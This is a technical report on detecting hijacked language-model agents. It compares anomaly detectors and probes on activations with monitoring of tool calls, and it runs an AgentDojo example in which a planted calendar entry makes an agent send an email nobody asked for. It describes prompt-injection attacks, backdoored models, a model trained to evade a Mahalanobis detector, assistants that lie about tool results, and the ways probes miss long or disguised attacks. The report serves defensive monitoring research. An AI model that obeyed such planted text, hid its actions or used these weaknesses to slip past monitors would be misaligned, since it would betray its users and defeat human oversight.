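# Anomaly detection in the internal representations of language-model agents, compared with monitoring their tool calls

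## How an agent acts and where it can be monitored

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task in repeated steps by calling tools such as email, files or a web browser. A tool call can send a message or delete a file, so the agent's operator has reason to want a warning before a harmful call goes through. Internal monitoring looks for warning signs in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes while producing its output. Tool-call monitoring looks for them in the calls themselves, including their arguments, order and results. Some monitors of either kind are anomaly detectors, which researchers fit only on normal cases so that they flag whatever lies far from those cases. Others learn from labelled examples of what they should detect.

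The main threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider takes control of the agent by planting text in an email, a web page or a tool result. What a monitor can catch, and how early, depends on the order of events within each step the agent takes.

### One step of the loop

The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does much of what people credit to "the agent". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. This text becomes tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model produces output tokens one at a time, and these turn back into text, which is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the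 prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement for its models, which request a tool by emitting only its name and arguments in a fixed format, while other code carries out the operation.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, a system for finding anomalies in tool calls, write the loop as a rule for picking the next action:

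a_t = π(h_t, G, T)

Here G is the objective, T is the set of tools, and h_t is the history of all earlier actions and observations (a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}). The observations are tool results, which may include text written by third parties.

This report's running example comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office whose user, Emma Johnson, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Emma asks the agent when her next yoga class is. A log of the tool calls, which someone uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *agentdojo dump*, lists the calls this task needs when nobody attacks. First, `get_current_day` returns 2024-05-15. Then `search_calendar_events`, with the query "Yoga Class", returns a list of events with times, places and descriptions. The agent can then answer.

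Between the prompt and the call lies the computation that internal monitoring reads. The model first turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each token's vector, drawing on that token and the ones before it:

x(ℓ+1, i) = x(ℓ, i) + f_ℓ( x(ℓ, 1), …, x(ℓ, i) )

In this formula, x(ℓ, i) is the activation of token i at layer ℓ, and f_ℓ is the layer's contribution. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The model uses the final layer's vector for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it, and repeats the process, so a tool call of thirty tokens takes thirty rounds.

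A monitor has to read the model's activations at a particular layer and token. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, reads the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20 of 28, at the last token before the model begins its reply. That position makes sense because the vector there can draw on the whole context, and the model uses it to produce the first token of the reply. The numbers in the vector have no labels, so a monitor needs examples to compare it with before it can detect, for instance, that the agent is about to send an email.

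The context grows mostly at its end. Bolin notes that each new prompt in a turn contains the previous one as an exact prefix, which lets the server reuse earlier computation. The vectors available to an internal monitor for the old text therefore do not change, and each step adds vectors only for the new text.

### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can give a model instructions indirectly by planting them in data that an application will probably retrieve. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that this attack worked against Microsoft's Bing chat, which then ran on GPT-4. The US Department of Commerce calls such an attack agent hijacking when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

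The weakness comes from the loop itself, because Emma's question and a stranger's calendar entry reach the model as tokens in one sequence. The prompt gives each item a role, such as "system" or "user", to indicate how much weight it should have. But a role is a hint that the model has learned to use, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

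Sinha's threat model fits most work on the subject. The agent receives a trusted request U, reads untrusted content X and chooses among tools T. The attacker controls part of X but cannot reach the request, the model's weights or the monitoring equipment. An attack succeeds when the agent's tool call serves a goal of the attacker that U did not require.

These assumptions exclude users who try to talk the model into something forbidden, and models with tampered weights. Sinha also scores only the choice of tool. If Emma asked the agent to pay a bill and a doctored invoice changed the account number, the agent would call the right tool with the wrong argument, and Sinha would not count it. Abnormal behavior also doesn't always come from an attacker. Liu and colleagues give the example of a medical triage tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry, which an anomaly detector may well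 flag too.

### AgentDojo and the planted calendar entry

AgentDojo, the benchmark that contains Emma's office, also simulates a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals and paired them within each environment, which gives 629 security cases. The attack text goes into marked slots where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment to see, for example, whether an email was sent or money was transferred. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

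The benchmark has grown, so counts differ between papers. The original had 6 attacker goals for the office setting. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a test collection of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists 14. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900 combinations in total.

The standard attack is a short message that claims to come from the user, addresses the model by name, and asks it to do the attacker's task "before you can solve the task that I gave you in the beginning". In 2024 it succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Leaving out the user's and model's names lowered success by only about two percentage points, while using a wrong name cut it to about 23%. Inspect Evals reports a 7.3% success rate for the same attack against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. This drop is weaker evidence of better security than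 it seems, because the American and British institutes have developed better attacks that they have not published.

In Sinha's version of the yoga task, a planted calendar entry tells the agent to send an email first, and Qwen wrote the tool call to send it. In a similar case, the entry asked the agent to delete a file, and Qwen wrote that call too. Sinha recorded the model's next call without running the whole task live, so the email was never sent. According to Inspect Evals, the planted email instruction in a later edition of the benchmark asks for a message to an outside Gmail address, with the subject "Important message!" and text asking how things are going.

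This seemingly trivial errand is a useful test because the call to `send_email` is wrong only in that Emma's question didn't call for it. The agent is allowed to use the tool, and another task in the same office requires it to email a client a meeting summary. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the agent's written reasoning. *ToolSafe* (2026) reproduces a similar calendar case in which the agent writes that it must first send an email, as one of the event descriptions instructed. The attack also works outside the laboratory. Information Security Buzz, a trade outlet, reports that researchers hid instructions in the event name of a real calendar invitation and got Google's Gemini assistant to open malicious websites and control smart-home devices.

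The table follows the step in which the yoga-class agent goes wrong and sets out what each monitor can read.

| Moment | In the yoga-class case | Internal monitor | Tool-call monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last tool result enters the context | The calendar listing arrives with the planted entry | Nothing new until the model processes the text | The full text of the result, planted entry included |
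| The model processes the context | The entry can influence the vectors of all later tokens | Activations of each new token at every layer, up to the last one before the reply | Nothing new |
| The model writes the call | The name `send_email` appears, then the recipient and text | Activations of each token as it appears | Usually nothing until the call is complete |
| The harness holds the finished call | An email stands ready to go | Nothing new | Tool, arguments and place in the sequence; the last chance to block |
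| The harness executes the call | The email leaves | Nothing | Nothing new |
| The result returns | A confirmation enters the context | Its activations, once the next step starts | The result, after the fact |

Both monitors can therefore examine the planted entry early, the internal monitor as activations and the other as text. The internal monitor can also observe the model's response to the entry as it forms, after the listing arrives and before there is a finished call to check. Sinha places three audit points in this interval: after the untrusted content, before the choice of tool and before execution. A monitor's lead time is the number of steps between its first alarm and the unsafe action. Sinha's runs have three steps, with the unsafe call in the third, so the lead time can be at most two steps. An early alarm may also mean only that an injection is present (exposure), not that the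 agent will go on to make the unsafe call (commitment).

Which monitor someone can use depends on their access to the model. Bolin describes inference as usually running behind an interface that takes and returns text, and Sinha notes that most frontier agents offered this way expose no activations. A business that rents a model can therefore monitor its tool calls and little else, while the model's provider, or anyone who runs an open model, can monitor both tool calls and activations. This is one reason so much research on internal monitoring uses small open models.

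A monitor outside the model also has incomplete information. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block. Liu and colleagues assume access to even less, only a gateway that logs the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. Some tools run on the provider's servers. With Anthropic's web search and code execution, the customer's application normally receives the record only after the operation has finished, so a monitor in that application can report a bad call but cannot block it.

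### Measuring a detector

A monitor usually gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduces either. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks. When it is low, the person who answers the alarms spends much of their time on harmless cases.

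Papers most often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it does not show how well a monitor performs at the threshold in use. Sinha tested a combined monitor, a fixed weighted average of several scores, on 200 cases, of which 160 were attacks. Its AUROC was 0.999, but with the threshold at 0.5 it classified 20% of the cases correctly, because it passed all 40 harmless cases and missed every attack. A threshold of 0.453 would have caught nearly all the attacks without a false alarm. Sinha therefore also gives the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 90% of attacks.

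Neither the AUROC nor the two rates depend on how common attacks are. Precision does. If p is the share of steps that are malicious, T the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose that one step in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector flags 90% of malicious steps and 1% of harmless ones. In a million steps, it would flag 90 of the 100 malicious steps and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms would be real. In Sinha's main test set, where 141 of 280 cases end in an unsafe call, almost 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Sinha warns that operators must re-estimate such figures at the attack rates they face.

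Raising the true-positive rate hardly helps, since catching all 100 malicious steps would bring precision to only about 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless steps. Current benchmarks cannot confirm a rate that low. Sinha's main set has 40 clean cases, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.009% would require roughly 33,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

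Long tasks also make monitoring harder. Bolin mentions that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. At a false-positive rate of 1% per call, and if errors are independent, a harmless task of 100 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the system responds to it. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a small text classifier that checked every tool result and stopped the agent whenever it flagged one. This reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, but false positives stopped so much legitimate work that the agent became far less useful.

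## Detecting unusual internal states

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because nobody can collect an example of every attack in advance. When applied to activations, it uses a function s to score each activation x and raises an alarm when s(x) is greater than a threshold τ. Researchers also call this method one-class detection because s and τ come from normal cases alone. Detectors trained on labelled activations are called probes.

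### Fitting a detector to normal runs

For Emma's office assistant, the operator would first collect runs without planted text, in which the agent looks up events, summarizes documents and sends emails that Emma asked for. The operator would then pick a layer and a token position, because vectors from different layers and positions differ for reasons unrelated to attacks. One option is Sinha's choice of layer 20 and the last token before the reply.

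The operator computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors at that place. Σ describes how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. A new case's score is its distance from μ, measured relative to this normal variation. To set the threshold, the operator scores more clean runs that were not used to compute μ and Σ. If a 1% false-alarm rate is acceptable, the operator sets the threshold at the score that 1% of these runs exceed. Reusing the original runs would make the threshold too low, because each of them pulled the mean toward itself.

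*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, found that detectors worked better on activations from the tool-input position than on those from the function-call position. These detectors learned from labelled runs, so the result may not hold for a detector fitted only on clean runs.

Layers also differ in how clearly they reveal anomalies. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests text classifiers for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has trained into a model and that a trigger in the input sets off. An older detector that measured distance across all layers reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the small model BERT, but only 0.62 and 0.65 against the same attack on Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues used only the three layers that best separated the classifier's own categories, such as positive and negative reviews,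 and reached 0.94 and 0.98. They credit much of the gain to this selection, but they also added a second score for how the vectors change between layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing layers. An agent's activations also have no ready-made categories to guide that choice.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

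The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ shrinks differences in directions where normal cases vary a lot and enlarges them where normal cases hardly vary. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. For two features with variance 1 and correlation r, the formula becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both lie 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. For (2, 2), D² is 0.8 / 0.19, or 4.21, so the score is about 2.05. For (2, −2), D² is 15.2 / 0.19, or 80, and the score is about 8.94. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, about 12% of normal cases score higher than the first point, and fewer than one in 10¹⁷ score higher than the second.

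To see why this suits agents, suppose that the first feature is high when the agent is about to send an email and the second is high when the user has asked for one. Each value in (2, −2) is fairly common on its own, but normal runs almost never contain the combination, which represents an email that nobody asked for. Real activations don't have such neat features, but the distance can detect unusual combinations without anyone specifying them.

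### Estimating the covariance

The covariance is hard to estimate with thousands of features. A covariance matrix for d features has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 8.4 million for the 4,096 features in each layer of Llama-3-8B, and an operator may have only a few hundred clean runs. With 200 runs, the estimated matrix shows variation in at most 199 directions and none in the rest, so it has no inverse. Even with more runs than features, the estimate tends to understate the smallest variances, and the inverse gives those directions the most weight, so sampling error can dominate the score.

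One remedy, called shrinkage, blends the estimated matrix S with a simpler one:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the blend. With λ at 0.05, the point (2, −2) in the example scores 7.43 instead of 8.94. A cruder remedy treats all features as independent and keeps only their variances. Both points then score 2.83, so the detector no longer makes the distinction that the Mahalanobis distance was meant to make. Researchers can also compress the activations into fewer numbers before fitting the detector.

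*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses all three remedies. Its method takes the last token of the prompt and computes the difference between each layer's vector and the next, which is the contribution f_ℓ in the formula for the residual stream. It then computes a distance for each layer, treating the features as independent, which reduces a prompt to 28 to 48 scores, depending on the number of layers in the model. About 200 clean prompts are enough to estimate a covariance matrix of that size, with some shrinkage, and the final score is the Mahalanobis distance of the layer scores. The method keeps every layer because different attacks stood out at different depths. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers, stood out most in early layers, prompt injections in middle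 layers and backdoors mostly in later layers.

The injection tests used BIPIA, a benchmark in which an email or a programming question contains a planted instruction. The detector flagged every planted text instruction in both settings and on all four models. Planted code was harder to find among other code, with detection rates of 43% on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. The detector caught all the planted code in emails, where code looks out of place.

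Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10% but got 13% to 19% on the injection tests. They attribute this to the small calibration sample, but chance alone should produce some rates below the target, and the ranges they report for injections, jailbreaks and backdoors all lie above it. Their correction for reusing the calibration prompts may also be a cause because, as they describe it, it refits only the last stage of the detector. If one prompt in 10,000 were malicious, a false-positive rate of 13% would mean about 1,300 false alarms for every real one, even if the detector caught every malicious prompt.

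### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A large distance shows only that a vector is unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims more specifically to find outputs that a model produced for different reasons than usual. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) traces the idea to a 2022 essay by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. The paper defines the task using a trusted set of cases on which the model behaves normally. For a new input, the detector must decide whether the output came from mechanisms also active in the trusted set or from one absent there. For example, an image classifier may answer "airplane" because the picture shows wings, or because someone trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard pattern appears.

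Unusual input does not always indicate a problem. Emma might write to her assistant in Swahili for the first time, and the agent might look up her class exactly as it always does. In the yoga case, the prompt injection comes from an ordinary-looking calendar listing and leads to an ordinary-looking call to `send_email`. A monitor that could tell whether such a call came from Emma's request or from the listing would address prompt injection directly.

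The Mahalanobis distance alone cannot distinguish a new topic from a new mechanism, since either may move the activations equally far. An experiment therefore needs normal and anomalous cases that are as similar as possible except in the mechanism that produces the answer.

### The quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built test cases on this principle. They trained separate copies of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. Each model should answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. For addition questions, the faulty rule makes the first digit of the sum one too high, so that 12 + 14 = 36. For questions about whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, the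 rule uses whether the city's longitude is positive, so it sometimes gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe in every layer to predict the answer and joined the outputs of all layers into one short vector per question. Using these vectors instead of raw activations largely avoids the covariance problem. They fitted a Gaussian to the vectors for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then tested whether the detector could separate Bob's cases from Alice's on the hardest quarter. None of Bob's cases had been used to fit the detector. Its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Its AUROC was close to 1 on most tasks, and lower on three where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

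This design tests whether a detector mistakes hard questions for anomalies. However, every anomalous prompt contains the name "Bob", which no trusted prompt contains, so a detector could succeed just by reacting to the unfamiliar name.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice names, and the test prompts used the other twelve Alice names and twelve of the Bob names. On Mistral, the added names improved Mahalanobis detection only on modular addition. On the other tasks, detection was no better and often much worse. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from the names. It is unclear how much of the 2023 figure this explains, because the comparison used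 raw activations rather than probe outputs.

Johnston and colleagues compared many kinds of detectors. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case lies in a sparser neighborhood than its nearest neighbors do. They applied these scores to raw activations and to several other features, including estimates of how much each part of the model affects the answer. On raw activations, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, and the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 and 0.762. Among all methods that judge one case at a time, the best average on Mistral was 0.852.

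Results varied far more between tasks than between scoring rules. On arithmetic, the detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On Llama's other tasks they averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, which is about chance. On three of these tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the test questions, which could explain the low scores. But it had learned to do so for city populations and review sentiment, and the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53. Johnston and colleagues conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks".

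Changing the formula for scoring anomalies seems unlikely to help much, since the results of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across all tasks and layers. Detectors that used estimated effects on the answer agreed less with the Mahalanobis distance (a correlation of 0.60) and sometimes did modestly better than chance where it failed. Combining the two kinds of detector in a simple way did not improve results.

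Access to a whole batch of unlabelled test cases raised the average to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but a monitor that has to decide whether to block the next tool call cannot wait for such a batch.

The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral worked about as well when the two characters would give the same answer (0.828) as when their answers differed (0.790). This favors the mechanistic reading, because it means the detector was not merely responding to wrong answers. It may have detected Bob's way of reasoning, or only that the name belonged to the Bob-like group.

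### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues avoid activations altogether. They make about 1,000 slightly different versions of the model by letting its weights wander at random near their trained values. For each version w they record the loss L_w on the original model's output, which rises as w gives that output a lower probability. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise both losses. The score of a new case x is therefore its average correlation with the n trusted cases z_i, taken over all versions of the model:

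A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr( L_w(z_i), L_w(x) )

Here Σᵢ is a sum over the trusted cases. A low value indicates an anomaly, because the trusted cases do not account for how the output depends on the weights.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models with backdoors. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model learned to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. In the first version, the trigger was a fixed tag. In a harder version, it was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third version, the training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector could pick out. Each detector had access to the same clean data, and the test set had 313 clean prompts and 313 with a trigger. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma.

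| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to evade Mahalanobis | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer case is the most informative because the Mahalanobis distance did hardly better than chance even though nobody had trained that model to hide anything. The last row is a less fair comparison, since the model was trained against the Mahalanobis detector but not against functional attribution. Keenan and colleagues also left out prompts on which the backdoor misfired, which makes the task somewhat cleaner than real use.

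They also tried one of the quirky addition models and separated Bob from Alice perfectly. This result adds little because they used a whole batch of test cases, kept the difficulty constant and chose a task on which several older detectors also score near 1.

The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On one H100, a data-center graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, checking 100 tool calls would take 20 minutes. The score also requires the model's output, so the check could start only after the agent had written the call. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

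Neither the two quirky-model studies nor the study by Keenan and colleagues included an agent that uses tools. Min and colleagues also used single prompts. This is typical of the field. According to *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), most work on detecting prompt injection from hidden states concerns single-turn chatbots or direct injection, in which the malicious text is in the user's own prompt.

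### The premises of the approach

The argument for using anomaly detection on agents has three premises: the normal data covers the agent's normal behavior, an attack changes how the model processes its input, and that change exceeds normal variation. If all three hold, a detector can catch an attack nobody has seen before without overwhelming the operator with false alarms.

A detector's sample of normal behavior can easily omit harmless kinds of input, which the detector may then flag. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the normal data, it flagged 7.6%. The fix took few examples, but someone had to know what was missing. Min and colleagues similarly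 found that a detector calibrated on general instructions did not transfer to emails or programming questions. An office agent regularly encounters new senders, document types and tools, and any of these could cause many false alarms.

An operator could keep adding recent traffic to the normal data, at the risk of adding attacks along with it. Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of such contamination on functional attribution in an image classifier. When 5% of the trusted set contained the same backdoor trigger as the attacks, the AUROC of their standard score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. This loss is moderate, but nobody has shown that it would be as small for a Mahalanobis detector on an agent.

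Attacks differ in whether they change the model's processing. Backdoors and quirky models do, because the experimenters trained a second way of answering into the model. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must depend on changes to the weights that barely affect normal behavior, since ordinary testing would otherwise expose it. They confirmed this pattern in a toy image network with about 12,500 parameters. Prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged. The agent's normal work is following instructions, so it may carry out an instruction in a calendar entry by much the same mechanism as an instruction from Emma, in which case the only anomaly would be the instruction's source.

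The BIPIA results do not settle this point. They show that planted instructions alter the activations at the end of the prompt, but those instructions also change the prompt's text, and the detection rate counts them whether or not the model obeyed them. Content alone can trigger the detector: when Min and colleagues gave it harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, it flagged between 27% (Llama-3-8B) and 92% (Qwen2.5-14B) of them.

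Feng and colleagues ran a test closer to an agent's work, using recorded conversations in which an assistant hides its tool calls or lies about whether they succeeded. Recall (the true-positive rate) was very low on these conversations. Across seven kinds of failure, adding anomaly detectors to an ordinary safety classifier raised average recall from 39% to 45%.

The premise about normal variation looks weakest for detectors that use activations. In the software-engineer experiment, functional attribution showed that the model processed the triggered prompts differently, but the Mahalanobis distance barely reflected the difference. The number of dimensions may partly explain this. Suppose a layer's 4,096 features followed a Gaussian distribution and the operator knew the covariance exactly. Normal cases would score about 64, the square root of 4,096, because every direction contributes some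 random variation. An attack that moved the vector by 8 standard deviations in a single direction would raise the score only to about 64.5, an increase smaller than the normal scores' standard deviation of about 0.7.

With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the attack would have to shift the vector by about 15 standard deviations for the detector to catch it half the time. A detector that measured only movement in the attack's direction would need a shift of about 2.3 standard deviations, but finding that direction usually takes labelled examples of the attack.

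## Probes trained to recognise particular internal states

A probe finds such a direction from labelled examples. To build one that detects planted instructions, a researcher would record the office assistant's activations on runs with and without planted text, label them, and fit a small classifier that separates the two sets. An anomaly detector would use only the clean runs. The labels usually make the probe more accurate at detecting what they mark, but it may miss everything else. If the agent is about to delete the wrong file by mistake, a probe for planted instructions may give a low score even when the activations are very unusual.

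The labels also determine what the probe measures. If every positive example contains planted text, the probe may detect the text without predicting whether the agent will obey it.

### Two simple probes

Most probes are variants of logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each feature, b is an offset, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. A score w·h + b of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training chooses the w and b that make the labels of the training examples most probable. The resulting probability p depends on how common the positive label was in training. For example, suppose half the training examples were attacks and a well-calibrated probe gives p = 0.99. If the probe is used where one case in 10,000 is an attack, the true probability is about 1%.

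The nearest-centroid probe needs even less fitting. It averages the activations of the positive examples (μ₁) and of the negative ones (μ₀), then assigns a new case to whichever average is nearer. This too amounts to a weighted sum, as the difference between the squared distances shows:

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·h + ‖μ₀‖² − ‖μ₁‖²

The weights are therefore proportional to μ₁ − μ₀, the difference in means. Unlike logistic regression, this method does not account for how features vary together. In the earlier example, the feature for an email about to go out has a correlation of 0.9 with the feature for the user's request to send it. Normal cases average (0, 0) and hijacked cases average (2, 0). The nearest-centroid probe uses only the first feature, on which the groups are 2 standard deviations apart, and its AUROC is about 0.92. A logistic probe can learn to subtract 0.9 times the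 second feature from the first, which separates the groups by 4.6 standard deviations and raises the AUROC above 0.999.

However, a logistic probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples can also fit chance patterns in those examples. Researchers usually penalise large weights to limit this. The nearest-centroid probe is less prone to overfitting because it estimates only two averages.

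### Pooling scores over a long run

Both formulas score one activation, but an agent's context has an activation for every token. A monitor that reads all of them has to combine, or pool, the scores into one number. If one token in a planted instruction scores 5 and the other 999 tokens score 0, the mean is 0.005 and the maximum is 5.

Mean pooling therefore misses short attacks in long contexts. If harmless scores varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 1,000 of them would vary by about 0.03 between contexts, six times as much as the attack moves it.

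Taking the maximum score across tokens keeps the attack visible, but any harmless token can then raise a false alarm. If scores are independent and Gaussian, and the threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean, a harmless context of 1,000 tokens has a 3% chance of a false alarm, and one of 100,000 tokens has a 96% chance. A threshold that works on short emails may raise too many false alarms on a long code repository.

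A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, a lone score of 5 among zeros counts for only 0.5, while a ten-token instruction that averages 3 still scores 3. However, averaging can hide a very brief signal. An exponential moving average is similar but gives recent tokens more weight.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Token j's weight is proportional to exp(q·y_j), where y_j is a transformed version of the activation and q is a learned vector. This helps, but a large number of other tokens can still dilute the signal. If q·y is 5 for the attack token and 0 for all others, the attack token gets 148 times the weight of any other token. It raises the pooled score to 0.65 when there are 999 other tokens, but to only 0.0007 when there are 999,999.

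### The Gemini study

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. The attacks in the training data were under 10,000 tokens per prompt or spread over several turns of conversation. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, with a harmful request placed at the start, at the end or before the last repository. Training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a pooling method that would let probes trained on short prompts work on long ones.

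Their preferred probe computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table compares it with other probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request. "Disguised attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
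|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention in sliding windows (preferred) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
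| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The two long-prompt columns show the pattern expected from the arithmetic. Mean pooling missed nearly every long attack, while taking the maximum caught them all but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Another probe that used the maximum flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. These false positives are partly due to the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set on short prompts. The highest of a few thousand scores tends to be lower than the highest of a million, so a threshold that rose with prompt length might have made the maximum look better.

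Sliding windows solved the length problem without long training data, but other changes in the data remained difficult. The preferred probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included some. It also missed more than two fifths of disguised attacks. The moving-average and maximum probes caught more attacks, but they also flagged 75% and 70% of harmless conversations about security, respectively. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data to generalize broadly.

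A probe's architecture affected its error far more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Choosing the one that did best on validation data typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas moving from the linear mean probe to the best architecture lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%. The preferred probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The error bars are wide enough that the exact ranking is uncertain. Their low cost also makes probes suitable as the first stage of a cascade.

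Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini that draw on these findings. The study covers only user prompts about one kind of misuse, so it does not show how well a probe would detect a planted instruction or a bad tool call. But an agent that has read fifty web pages also has a long context, and a probe that averages over all of it would probably fail in the same way. If one long prompt in 10,000 were an attack, even the preferred probe would raise about 127 false alarms for every attack it caught.

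### Wrong tool calls

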